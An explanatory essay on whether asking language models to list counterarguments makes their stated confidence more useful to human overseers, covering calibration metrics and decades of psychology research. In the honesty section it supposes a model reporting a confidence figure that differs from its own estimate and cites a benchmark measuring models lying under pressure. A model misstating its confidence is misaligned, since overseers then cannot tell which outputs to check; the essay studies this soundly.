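# Can generating counterarguments make AI systems honestly uncertain for human overseers?

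## Calibration, discrimination and honesty

The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants can attach a confidence to each answer, such as "80% sure", but these figures tend to be too high. One proposed remedy is to add a line to the prompt telling the model to list reasons its answer could be wrong before it states its confidence. Psychologists call this kind of instruction "consider the opposite", and they tested it on people decades before anyone tried it on machines. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that volunteers judged their chances of being right more accurately after writing down a reason against their own answer.

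An overseer has to decide which of a language model's outputs to accept, check or reject. Checking takes time, so the overseer would like to use the model's confidence to choose which ones to check.

Suppose an overseer receives 100 answers and can check 40 of them. Sixty are right and 40 are wrong, but the overseer doesn't know which, and the model has rated every answer 90% likely to be right. These numbers are invented, but real overconfidence can be worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), AI agents reviewed proposed solutions to 100 programming tasks. The agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate on average, but 35% of the solutions worked.

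Would it help the overseer if the model argued against itself first? That depends on what the exercise does to all those 90s.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so about 70% of the answers it marks 70% are correct. Koriat and colleagues used the same definition for people. Calibration applies only to batches of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

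The crudest measure of failure is overconfidence, which is average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right, when the difference is positive. For the 100 answers it is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence (ten groups is common), take the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

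ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

All 100 answers sit in one group here, so the ECE is 0.30 as well.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If a model got 60 of 100 answers right and marked all of them 60%, its ECE would be exactly 0. Weather forecasters have long had the same problem. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the example of a forecast for the Fourth of July in Seattle based only on the temperatures of past Fourths of July. Such a forecast is calibrated by construction but contains no information about this year's weather.

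The Brier score is harder to fool. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. If the model gives 90% confidence to every answer, it scores 0.01 on each right answer and 0.81 on each wrong one, which averages 0.33 when 60% of its answers are right. It would have done better by giving 50% to every answer, which scores 0.25 however many are right.

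The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best by stating the probability it believes. Suppose a forecaster believes an answer has probability *p* of being right and reports *q*. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the expected penalty is lowest only when *q* equals *p*. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, a forecaster who believed 60% would expect to lose 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q, or 0.6 − 0.2q, and would do best by reporting 100%.

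### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Ties count as half (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026), so a model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, whether that confidence is 90% or 60%. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so subtracting the same amount from all of them doesn't change it.

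Suppose that writing counterarguments lowers the model's average confidence from 90% to 60%. This could be a uniform shift, in which confidence drops by 30 points for right and wrong answers alike. It could also be a differential shift, in which confidence drops more for wrong answers, for example to 30%, than for right ones, for example to 80%. The average is 60% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues drew this distinction to find out whether telling an AI reviewer to look for bugs adds information or merely lowers its estimates.

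| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 16 on average |
| 60% on everything (uniform shift) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 16 on average |
| 80% on right answers, 30% on wrong (differential shift) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1 | all 40 |

When every answer is marked 60%, the overseer has no reason to check one rather than another. Forty random checks find 16 errors and miss the other 24, just as they did when every answer was marked 90%. After the differential shift, the overseer checks the 40 answers marked 30% and catches all 40 errors. The uniform 60% still gets the better ECE, though it is less useful to the overseer.

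The Brier score ranks them correctly, and a breakdown that Koriat and colleagues used shows how. The score equals a knowledge term plus a calibration term minus a resolution term. Knowledge depends only on the share of right answers and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row. Calibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between answers with different stated confidence. The uniform shift reduces the calibration term from 0.09 to zero and leaves resolution at zero, so the score is 0.24. The differential shift leaves a calibration term of 0.06 but raises resolution to 0.24, so the score is 0.24 + 0.06 − 0.24 = 0.06.

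A uniform shift does have some value, because an overseer who sees 60% instead of 90% might ask for more time or refuse the whole batch. Roughly, calibration helps an overseer decide how much to check, and discrimination helps them decide which answers to check. Discrimination without calibration can also go wrong. After the differential shift, an overseer who automatically accepts anything above 85% would check all 100 answers, because even the right ones have only 80% confidence. But anyone with a record of the model's past accuracy on similar questions can subtract 30 points without asking for counterarguments, so there is little point in generating them if they only produce a uniform shift.

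A model's confidence rarely separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong, and the model lowers its confidence equally on 24 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones, leaving the rest at the same higher confidence. AUROC is then about 0.67. An overseer who checks those 40 low-confidence answers finds 24 errors and misses 16, whereas checking 40 at random would find 16 on average. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports similar measures alongside AUROC and ECE: the share of would-be errors that review catches and the share of wrong decisions that escape it. Overseers probably care most about these two shares.

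In real models too, one source of confidence can be better calibrated than another but worse at discriminating between right and wrong answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of confidence for one model that answered 63% of a set of multi-step questions correctly. The probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 but a poor ECE of 0.36. A probe, meaning a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. The probe also had a better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.36, but writing "63%" on every answer would have scored 0.23. The word probabilities were the better guide to which answers to check, even though their ECE and Brier score were worse.

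### Where a model's confidence comes from

Those word probabilities are one of three common sources. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns each one a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is about 0.71. The model produces these probabilities without extra prompting, but an overseer may never see them because commercial interfaces don't always expose them, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes.

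Verbalized confidence is the probability a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. It works on almost any task and needs no special access. But it is sensitive to the wording of the request, and asking for counterarguments changes that wording. It also may not track correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared how well verbalized confidence predicted whether an answer was right with how well it predicted whether the model would later stand by that answer or decline to answer. Across eight pairings of model and dataset, numerical confidence was usually better at predicting commitment, with AUROC differences from −0.05 to +0.25.

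The remaining approach is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If seven of ten attempts give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 70%. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines the measure this way. The rationale is that a model that has learned a fact well should keep giving the same answer, but a model that has learned a misconception well will do so too, so agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is true.

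A model can be well calibrated by one of these signals and badly calibrated by another. The overseer usually has only the text, so verbalized confidence is the signal that counterarguments have to improve. Developers publish little that helps overseers judge it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures.

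### Honesty

The measures so far all compare a model's statements with the truth, not with what the model "thinks". Honesty depends on whether a statement matches the speaker's own view, so a speaker can be honest but mistaken.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately, since a model can have either without the other. They asked a model a factual question under pressure to give a false answer, and also asked it the same question several times in neutral terms. They treated a consistent neutral answer as the model's belief. A model was accurate if its belief matched the truth, and honest if its statement under pressure matched its belief.

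The same distinction applies to confidence. Here, a stated probability is honest if it matches the model's own estimate. (Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires an intent to mislead, but intent is hard to establish for a stray percentage, and the mismatch is a problem for the overseer either way.) If the model's own estimate is 90% for each of the same 100 answers and it writes 90%, its confidence is honest but badly calibrated. When told to list counterarguments, the model might write 60% throughout because lower numbers tend to follow such requests in the text it learned from, while its own estimate stays at 90%. Its stated confidence would then be perfectly calibrated but dishonest. In a worse case, the model's own estimates might be 80% for the right answers and 30% for the wrong ones, and it might still write 60% for all of them. The overseer would then not learn which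 answers the model considers likely to be wrong.

Even if a model's stated confidence is accurate on average, an overseer should care whether it reports an internal estimate, because otherwise it may not stay accurate. If 60% is a reflex set off by the prompt, the model will write 60% on an easier batch where 95% of its answers are correct, and again on a harder one where 20% are. An honest report of a good internal estimate is more likely to stay accurate under distribution shift, which is when people use a method on tasks that differ from those it was tuned on.

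A model's own estimate is hard to measure. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) sample further responses to the same question and count how many don't contradict the original claim. They call a match between expressed and internal confidence "faithful calibration", to distinguish it from calibration against the facts. Other researchers use probes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the information needed for a faithful confidence statement is already present in the model's internal activity, but that the model fails to use it when generating text. Neither method measures belief directly. Agreement between samples might reflect habit, and a probe trained to predict correctness could pick up information that plays no part in the model's own estimate. Judgments about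 honesty are therefore less certain than judgments about calibration, which require only the stated number and the right answer.

A model may write counterarguments that don't reflect its own view. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, doesn't count this as dishonest when the counterarguments are written on request. They are "performative assertions", which both sides know are not first-person claims. But the model offers the confidence it then states as its own assessment, and Anthropic asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has.

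Koriat and colleagues held that overconfidence comes partly from neglect of contrary evidence, in which case asking people for that evidence improves the judgment itself. Two of those colleagues, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, later suggested with MacGregor in *Categorical Confidence* (1983) that people might instead take the request as a hint to lower their stated confidence. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker argued in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002) that arguing the other side can even raise confidence, because people who struggle to find objections may conclude that there aren't many. Damani and colleagues proposed training the model with rewards built on a proper scoring rule, so that it learns to produce calibrated numbers.

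## The case that counterarguments correct one-sided thinking

Koriat and colleagues asked volunteers questions such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Someone who dimly remembers a painting of Romans and Sabine women will lean towards Rome almost at once. They then tend to look for more signs of Rome, such as the Latin sound of the name, and don't ask what might support India. By the time they write down a probability, nearly all the evidence they have gathered supports Rome. They're right in this case, but people search in the same way when their first hunch is wrong, and they can end up just as sure.

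Koriat and colleagues thought this bias could arise while people search their memory, once they favour an answer, or later, when they review the evidence and discount whatever doesn't fit. In either case, making people write down the contrary evidence should bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

More usefully, generating counterarguments should also lower confidence further for wrong answers than for right ones, if people take the objections they find seriously. Koriat and colleagues didn't put it in these terms, but a person with the right answer will usually find only weak objections and can stay confident, while someone with the wrong answer is more likely to find a strong one.

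Koriat and colleagues first had to address the possibility that people have a sound sense of how doubtful they are but are bad at turning it into numbers. In earlier studies, answers that people rated 70% likely were right about 60% of the time, answers rated 90% were right about 75% of the time, and answers rated certain were right about 80% of the time. The ratings were too high but in the right order. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had also given people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Almost all the improvement came after the first round, which suggests that people just learned to write smaller numbers. But the improvement didn't carry over to tasks with different content, and Koriat and colleagues took this as a sign that difficulty turning doubt into numbers wasn't the whole problem.

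### Writing down reasons for and against

In their first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered two sets of ten general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. For the first set, they picked an answer and wrote down a probability between 50% and 100%. For the second set, each question came on its own page with a table that had a column for each answer and rows for "reasons for" and "reasons against". Before choosing, the volunteers had to write down every reason they could find, including facts, vague memories, assumptions and gut feelings, and the researchers urged them to put something in all four cells. They then rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. This took about three minutes a question.

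With the ordinary instructions, the volunteers showed the usual overconfidence. Their calibration improved markedly when they used the table, because they were less confident and got more answers right. The remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers they rated at 90% or 100%, which is unfortunate because an overseer would be most inclined to accept those without checking.

Filling in the table involves several things at once, though, and any of them could have helped. Perhaps people just tried harder. In the second experiment, 200 new volunteers answered 30 questions in the ordinary way, then another 30 for which they wrote down one or two reasons after choosing an answer and before giving a probability. One group of 66 wrote the best reason they could think of for their choice, another 66 wrote the best reason against it, and the remaining 68 wrote one of each.

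Supporting reasons made almost no difference on any measure, presumably because people were already thinking of them. Contradicting reasons improved calibration significantly, though less than the full table had. The volunteers found them hard to write, and 11 people in that group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. Koriat and colleagues left those 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement was still significant with them included.

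The group that wrote one reason of each kind improved only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that effort explains the results, since that group did the most writing. It is also puzzling, because if supporting reasons do nothing and contradicting reasons help, writing both should help. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the contradicting reasons in this group were often of a weaker kind, which qualified the supporting reason or cast doubt on it and seldom raised anything independent. To test whether the order mattered, they had 44 more people write a reason for each answer before choosing. That didn't improve calibration either, although those people could still have chosen privately first. The researchers admitted that they didn't fully understand the result, but their best guess was that asking for even one supporting reason brings the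 bias back, unless the person has to look for every contrary reason, as in the first experiment.

If the same holds for language models, asking for one argument on each side may be a poor substitute for asking only for objections. People treated the two-sided request as a request to defend their answer and then add a caveat, even though it looks more balanced.

### Objections that people wrote and then ignored

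In the first experiment, 62 volunteers completed usable tables of reasons, with about three reasons per question. They gave more reasons for answers than against them, 18.3 versus 13.4 over the ten questions, and rated the first reason for an answer slightly stronger than the first reason against it.

Koriat and colleagues then calculated the correlation between confidence and each kind of reason. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation, with confidence rising as the reasons did, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

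| Kind of reason | Number of reasons | Strength of first reason | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Against the rejected answer | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| For the rejected answer | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Against the chosen answer | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The counterarguments, shown in the last two rows, had almost no relation to confidence. People who wrote a strong objection to their answer were about as confident as people who wrote a weak one.

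Koriat and colleagues thought that writing objections could help even if the strength of those objections made no difference. In their view, having to produce contrary reasons makes people less confident in general, which improves their calibration compared with people who don't have to. But when people decide how confident to be in one answer rather than another, they still go by the supporting evidence.

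That removes the contradiction, but it's a problem for the hopeful argument, which depends on people taking strong objections more seriously than weak ones, so that some answers lose more confidence than others. In this experiment, confidence apparently fell by about the same amount whatever the objection.

The zeros may be partly misleading because the volunteers filled in the table before they chose. Someone who found a strong reason for India would often have gone on to choose India, and that reason would then count as supporting the chosen answer. The most helpful strong objections would therefore be missing from the bottom two rows, leaving mostly those that hadn't changed people's choices. This would also fit the rise in correct answers. But it's a guess about the data, and it doesn't apply well to a model that lists objections only after it has committed to an answer.

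### Hindsight and biased reading

If one-sided search is a general habit, it should cause trouble beyond trivia questions. One example is hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) studied this bias using the results of scientific experiments. According to Koriat and colleagues, it shrank greatly when people wrote briefly about how they would have explained an outcome that hadn't happened. Fischhoff had already tried urging people to work harder and warning them about the bias, but neither reduced it.

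According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Chen and colleagues repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment in 2021 with a larger sample of 608 people. They found the bias again, with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, but did not repeat the test of the remedy.

Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and Hart (1988) tested the remedy on neuropsychologists, who read a patient's case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated how likely each diagnosis was. Others learned which one was correct and then said what probability they would have given it beforehand. Hindsight bias was less common among those who also had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be right. That is closer to the "one of each" instruction that failed for Koriat and colleagues. It may have worked here because a clinician can make an independent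 case for a rival diagnosis more easily than a student can for a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question. Roese and Vohs (2012) reviewed the research on hindsight and concluded that encouraging people to consider other causal explanations can reduce the bias.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) traced several biases in social judgment to a failure to consider opposing possibilities. One of their two experiments was about the death penalty. People with firm views on it tend to find a study well designed when it agrees with them and flawed when it doesn't. The researchers told some participants to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The first instruction corrected the bias better. Their other experiment, on how people test their impressions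 of someone's personality, gave a similar result.

The comparison with "be fair" is valuable because participants could tell from either instruction what the experimenter wanted. If they were only trying to please, a plain request for fairness should have worked at least as well. It seems that people who intend to be fair still need to know what to think about.

### Other alternatives besides the opposite

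Most of these studies had only two possibilities, so considering an alternative meant considering the opposite. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) used questions with more than two outcomes to find out how considering an alternative affects people's thinking.

Hirt and Markman started from the known effect that asking people to explain why something might happen makes them think it more likely, even though they know the event is hypothetical. Asking them to explain a different outcome as well removes the effect. Hirt and Markman considered whether people might be averaging the two outcomes they had explained, or might be so confused that they chose the middle of the scale. They proposed instead that the second explanation makes people realise the outcome is less predictable than they had thought, so they begin to imagine further possibilities themselves.

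In their first study, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful fire fighter, then rated how taking risks relates to success in the job, from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), with 7 for no relationship. Students who had explained why the relationship might be negative gave an average rating of 5.87, compared with 10.12 for those who had explained a positive one and 8.24 for those who had explained nothing. All six groups that explained two different relationships averaged between 8.24 and 8.93. Averaging the two explanations can't account for this, because explaining "negative" and "none" should then have produced lower ratings than explaining "positive" and "none". Confusion doesn't account for it either, because these students were as confident in their ratings as everyone else and hedged about as often when they justified them. They were also as likely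 to mention a relationship they hadn't explained as one they had.

The second study is harder to reconcile with Koriat and colleagues' mechanism. In it, 548 students predicted a football game between two invented high schools, Norwood and Medway. Some explained two versions of the same result, such as a narrow Norwood win and a crushing one, so they weren't producing a counterargument. They recalled more of the facts favouring the team whose wins they had explained, yet their predictions were no longer biased. So the exercise can work without bringing contrary evidence to mind, perhaps just by making people less attached to one story.

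Hirt and Markman's third study gives more reason to hope for a differential shift. The exercise worked better when people found the alternative plausible. If right answers tend to have less plausible rivals than wrong answers do, considering the rivals should lower confidence in right answers less than in wrong ones.

In the fire-fighter study, however, the second explanation removed only the effect of the first. It did not change what the students already believed about fire fighters. Hirt and Markman had balanced the case histories so that they contained no relationship between risk-taking and success, yet students who explained nothing estimated a correlation of 0.32, and those who explained two relationships estimated between 0.26 and 0.33. The students may have had good reasons for their belief, since the question was about fire fighters in general. Still, overconfidence may be easier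 to correct when it comes from having just argued for an answer than when it comes from earlier beliefs.

### Anchoring

An anchor is a number that people see before they make an estimate, and their estimates drift towards it even when they know it is arbitrary. Neither warnings about the effect nor prizes for accuracy reduce it. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) explained anchoring as another kind of one-sided search, in which people test whether the anchor could be the true value and so bring to mind facts that fit it.

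One study tested whether asking for counterarguments reduces anchoring, the effect of a suggested number on people's estimates. The participants were 60 car mechanics and dealers with more than five years in the job. An experimenter showed them a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, said he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, and asked for an estimate. He also told half of them that a friend thought the figure was too low (for 2,800) or too high (for 5,000), and asked what spoke against it. The average estimates for the two figures differed by 1,043 marks among the experts who weren't asked this question and by 347 marks among those who were.

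Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, ran a much larger test with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. In an online survey, participants saw a high or low number before setting a maximum number of days for answering citizens' emails and rating an employee's performance out of 100. Before answering, some gave two reasons why that number was inappropriate.

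| Estimate | Low and high anchor, no reasons | Low and high anchor, with reasons | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car (marks) | 2,520 and 3,563 | 2,783 and 3,130 | 67% |
| Days to answer an email | 3.7 and 23.7 | 5.2 and 19.0 | 31% |
| Performance rating | 69.7 and 88.2 | 71.7 and 81.6 | 47% |

All four of Nagtegaal and colleagues' comparisons were statistically significant, with effects ranging from 0.23 standard deviations for low performance ratings to 0.76 for high ones. That's a good result for a minute of typing. But more than half of the anchoring remained, in a survey that used short fictional scenarios and conditions the researchers had made favorable to the technique.

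In both studies, people could tell from the request which way the anchor was wrong. Someone asked to explain why a figure is too high may lower their estimate just because the request implies that they should. Mussweiler and Strack considered a version of this objection, in which the mechanics went along with the high figure out of politeness until the friend's remark made it easier to disagree. They replied that estimates also moved when the anchor was low, which politeness doesn't explain, since a customer wouldn't be offended to hear that his car is worth more than he thinks. They also found that, among experts who saw the high anchor, those who produced more arguments against it gave lower estimates. The correlation was −0.39, which just missed statistical significance, and there was no clear relationship for the low anchor. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the arguments themselves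 caused part of the shift.

Their second study, with 31 students, is less encouraging. The students estimated political probabilities, such as Chancellor Kohl's chance of winning the next German election, after comparing them with 20% or 80%. The researchers told them that these figures had been picked at random, which removes any reason for politeness. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, others listed three that it wouldn't, and others listed none. The arguments moved estimates up or down by about half a standard deviation, in whichever direction they pointed. They did this at both anchors, and the gap between the anchors didn't change significantly. (With about ten students in each group, only a large change would have shown up.)

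Arguments move an estimate in the direction they favor, which helps only when the estimate is wrong in the other direction. Mussweiler and Strack concede in a note that considering the opposite can distort a judgment that was accurate to begin with. If a model is overconfident on average, arguments against its answers move its confidence in the right direction on average, but they may wrongly lower its confidence in the answers it had right.

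### Language models and their own answers

The discussion so far has been about people. Whether the remedy also works for language models depends partly on whether they have the same fault, and some evidence suggests they have a version of it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a multiple-choice question with one possible answer and asked how confident they were that it was right. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. The researchers tested every option, right or wrong, both placed in the user's message and placed in the assistant's.

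Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and found that they were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own, which the researchers call "ownership bias". The average difference was 18 percentage points when the models wrote a percentage, 27 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high", and 16 when the researchers read off the probability that the model assigned to the answer being true. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points. The six models also showed it, on average, on mathematics problems, common misconceptions and questions without listed options.

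The models were more confident in answers they took as their own than in answers from the user, which is surprising because chat models are known for agreeing with their users. They were overconfident in both cases. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%, but the totals averaged between 135% and 243% for answers from the user, and between 198% and 315% for answers the model took as its own.

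The models resembled Koriat and colleagues' volunteers only in part, because they hadn't searched for evidence. The researchers put the answers into the assistant's message, including options the model would never have chosen, and the extra confidence still appeared. If this is the same fault that people have, it is only the second half, in which people review the evidence too favorably once they have an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own output, assuming it wouldn't have produced an answer it doubted. Some of the difference may also come from the wording, since the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

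Ownership isn't the main source of the models' overconfidence either. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they were made from, which had learned only to predict text. They measured ECE using the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. The further training that turns a base model into an assistant raised the average ECE by about 13 percentage points, while putting the question in chat format added less than three.

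Their remedy was to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking the model for its confidence. This improved calibration without retraining or counterarguments. They didn't test whether counterarguments would have the same effect. Counterarguments might not, because a model that treats any text in its own message as reliable might treat its own objections the same way, whether they are good or bad.

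Labeling an answer as the user's rather than the model's own didn't, on the whole, make confidence a better guide to whether the answer was right. Confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily under both labels. But the models gave one group of wrong answers almost no confidence when the user proposed them, and up to 60% when the same answers appeared as the models' own.

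## The case that counterarguments only push the numbers down

Koriat and colleagues' correlations suggest that the strength of people's objections made no difference to their confidence. If so, something else about the exercise may have lowered it. Fischhoff and colleagues suggested that the request itself might have done so. People don't normally list reasons against their own answers, so when an experimenter asks them to, some may conclude that the experimenter thinks they are too sure of themselves, and write 70% where they would have written 80%. This improves their calibration on a hard test, because most people's numbers are too high to begin with, but it could leave them underconfident on an easy one. In both cases, the hint would lower their numbers uniformly without helping them tell which of their answers are wrong.

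### Lower numbers without better self-knowledge

People can certainly lower their numbers without knowing themselves any better. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 general-knowledge questions to eight academics who studied confidence judgments, 15 people they had trained a year earlier and 12 people with no training. The results appear in Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on the research group's work for the US Navy. The untrained people were overconfident and the academics were underconfident. But as the academics' confidence rose, their accuracy rose no faster than the untrained people's did. The researchers concluded that the academics had made a "technical correction": they had read that people are overconfident, so they wrote smaller numbers. (A summary of the same study elsewhere in the report is a little kinder to the academics, and credits them with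 somewhat more sensitivity to how hard a question was.)

Fischhoff and colleagues wanted a method that would improve people's self-knowledge without hinting at whether they should raise or lower their confidence. They had 175 people answer 50 questions, sort them into three to six piles by how sure they felt, and only then give each pile a probability. The sorting was meant to make people compare the questions before thinking about numbers. It made almost no difference to overconfidence, which averaged 12.0 percentage points among the sorters and 12.1 among 48 people who had answered the same questions in the ordinary way. The sorters claimed to be certain of 17% of their answers instead of 25%, but they were still wrong on about a fifth of those. A repeat with 59 people in small, supervised groups gave no overall improvement either.

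Sorting's failure to reduce overconfidence supports the hint objection only indirectly. Nobody asked the sorters to think of contrary evidence, so Koriat and colleagues would also have expected them to stay overconfident. But people claimed certainty less often without getting better at judging when to claim it, which is a small example of what the critics had in mind.

One of the research group's two replies to the hint objection was that people in earlier studies had ignored much blunter hints. Telling participants that others like them were overconfident didn't change their answers, and neither did inviting them to write 50% for every question if they were only guessing. The academics are an awkward exception, since they apparently did adjust their numbers after reading about other people's mistakes.

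The other reply was an experiment by Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein. Some participants saw a question with one possible answer and judged whether that answer was true. Others saw the same question with a second possible answer added. The second answer gave people something to weigh against the first without suggesting that they should doubt themselves, and those who saw it were less overconfident and better calibrated. However, most earlier studies had used two answers and still found overconfidence, so showing a second answer isn't enough to eliminate it. And when Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein asked people to write down supporting and contradicting reasons, calibration didn't improve.

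The hint explanation fits that last result well. It also fits the puzzling result of Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, where asking for one reason on each side barely helped, since a request for both sides doesn't suggest that confidence should go down. But it fits poorly with their first experiment, where the table of reasons was just as even-handed and calibration improved the most. A hint to write smaller numbers also can't explain why people got more answers right with the table. *Known Unknowns*, by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, reports a rise from 62.9% to 69.7%.

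### Attempts to repeat the result

There may be little effect to explain. In *Option fixation*, Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) called the 1980 results promising but noted that researchers had since struggled to replicate them. They cited work by Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka, and a 1982 study of forecasts by MacGregor and Fischhoff. Fischhoff had helped produce the original result.

In the forecasting study, people predicted events in the coming month, such as elections and sports results, and said how sure they were. A difference between forecasting and other kinds of judgment seems unlikely to explain why the method failed. The researchers compared the forecasts with answers to general-knowledge questions of similar difficulty and found almost no difference in how people used the probability scale or how overconfident they were.

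A later study, *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010), tested 481 lawyers from 44 US states who had something at stake, because they were predicting the outcomes of their own cases. Each lawyer picked a case likely to go to trial within six to twelve months, stated the least they would count as a win, and gave the probability of achieving that or better. The researchers randomly chose some of the lawyers to list reasons they might fall short before giving the probability. After each case ended, the researchers telephoned the lawyer to find out the result.

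The researchers didn't treat everyone in the comparison group the same way. They recruited 59% of the lawyers at training seminars, where the lawyers filled in a paper questionnaire, and interviewed the rest by telephone. On the telephone, lawyers in the comparison group also gave reasons, but only after their estimate. At the seminars they gave none, because the researchers couldn't stop people from reading ahead. The researchers then combined the telephone and seminar lawyers, which left 212 who had been asked for reasons first and 269 who hadn't.

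Many of the 859 lawyers who made a prediction also dropped out. Of these, 331 had their trial postponed beyond the end of the study, and others changed jobs, stopped cooperating or couldn't remember which case they had picked. Listing reasons seems unlikely to delay a trial, so the dropouts probably didn't bias the comparison much. Merging the telephone and seminar lawyers is a slightly bigger worry, because if the two groups differed in confidence, an uneven mix could have hidden a small effect.

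The study would probably have detected a large effect, though. Average confidence was 64.3% both with and without reasons, while 57% of all the lawyers met their goal. Given how much individual answers varied, the data are hard to reconcile with a drop in confidence of more than about four points, and matching the success rate required a drop of about seven. Among lawyers who gave probabilities above 60%, average confidence was 75.7% with reasons and 76.6% without, and both groups were clearly overconfident.

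The two groups differed only among lawyers who put their chances below 45%. Those who hadn't listed reasons were far too pessimistic, while those who had were well calibrated. But the two groups' average confidence was almost the same (26% and 28%), so the difference in calibration came from how often they won. With 38 lawyers in one group and 27 in the other, that could easily be luck.

These results count against both the hint explanation and the method. The lawyers received much the same hint as Koriat and colleagues' volunteers, but their estimates didn't change. Perhaps they had already allowed for the objections they listed. The most common were weaknesses in the facts of the case, followed by unpredictable judges and juries, which any trial lawyer thinks about. Only 3% of the lawyers who gave reasons put the skill or preparation of the lawyers involved, including themselves, first.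 The researchers also kept in the analysis 18 of the 212 lawyers who wouldn't give any reason.

Defenders of counterarguments can point out that the lawyers had an unusually strong motive to stay confident. In earlier experiments by Babcock and Loewenstein, thinking about the weaknesses of one's own case did reduce bias, but the participants argued simulated cases assigned by the experimenters. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that bias is harder to reduce when the case is real and people are committed to the client. If so, the method might work better on a language model, which has no client.

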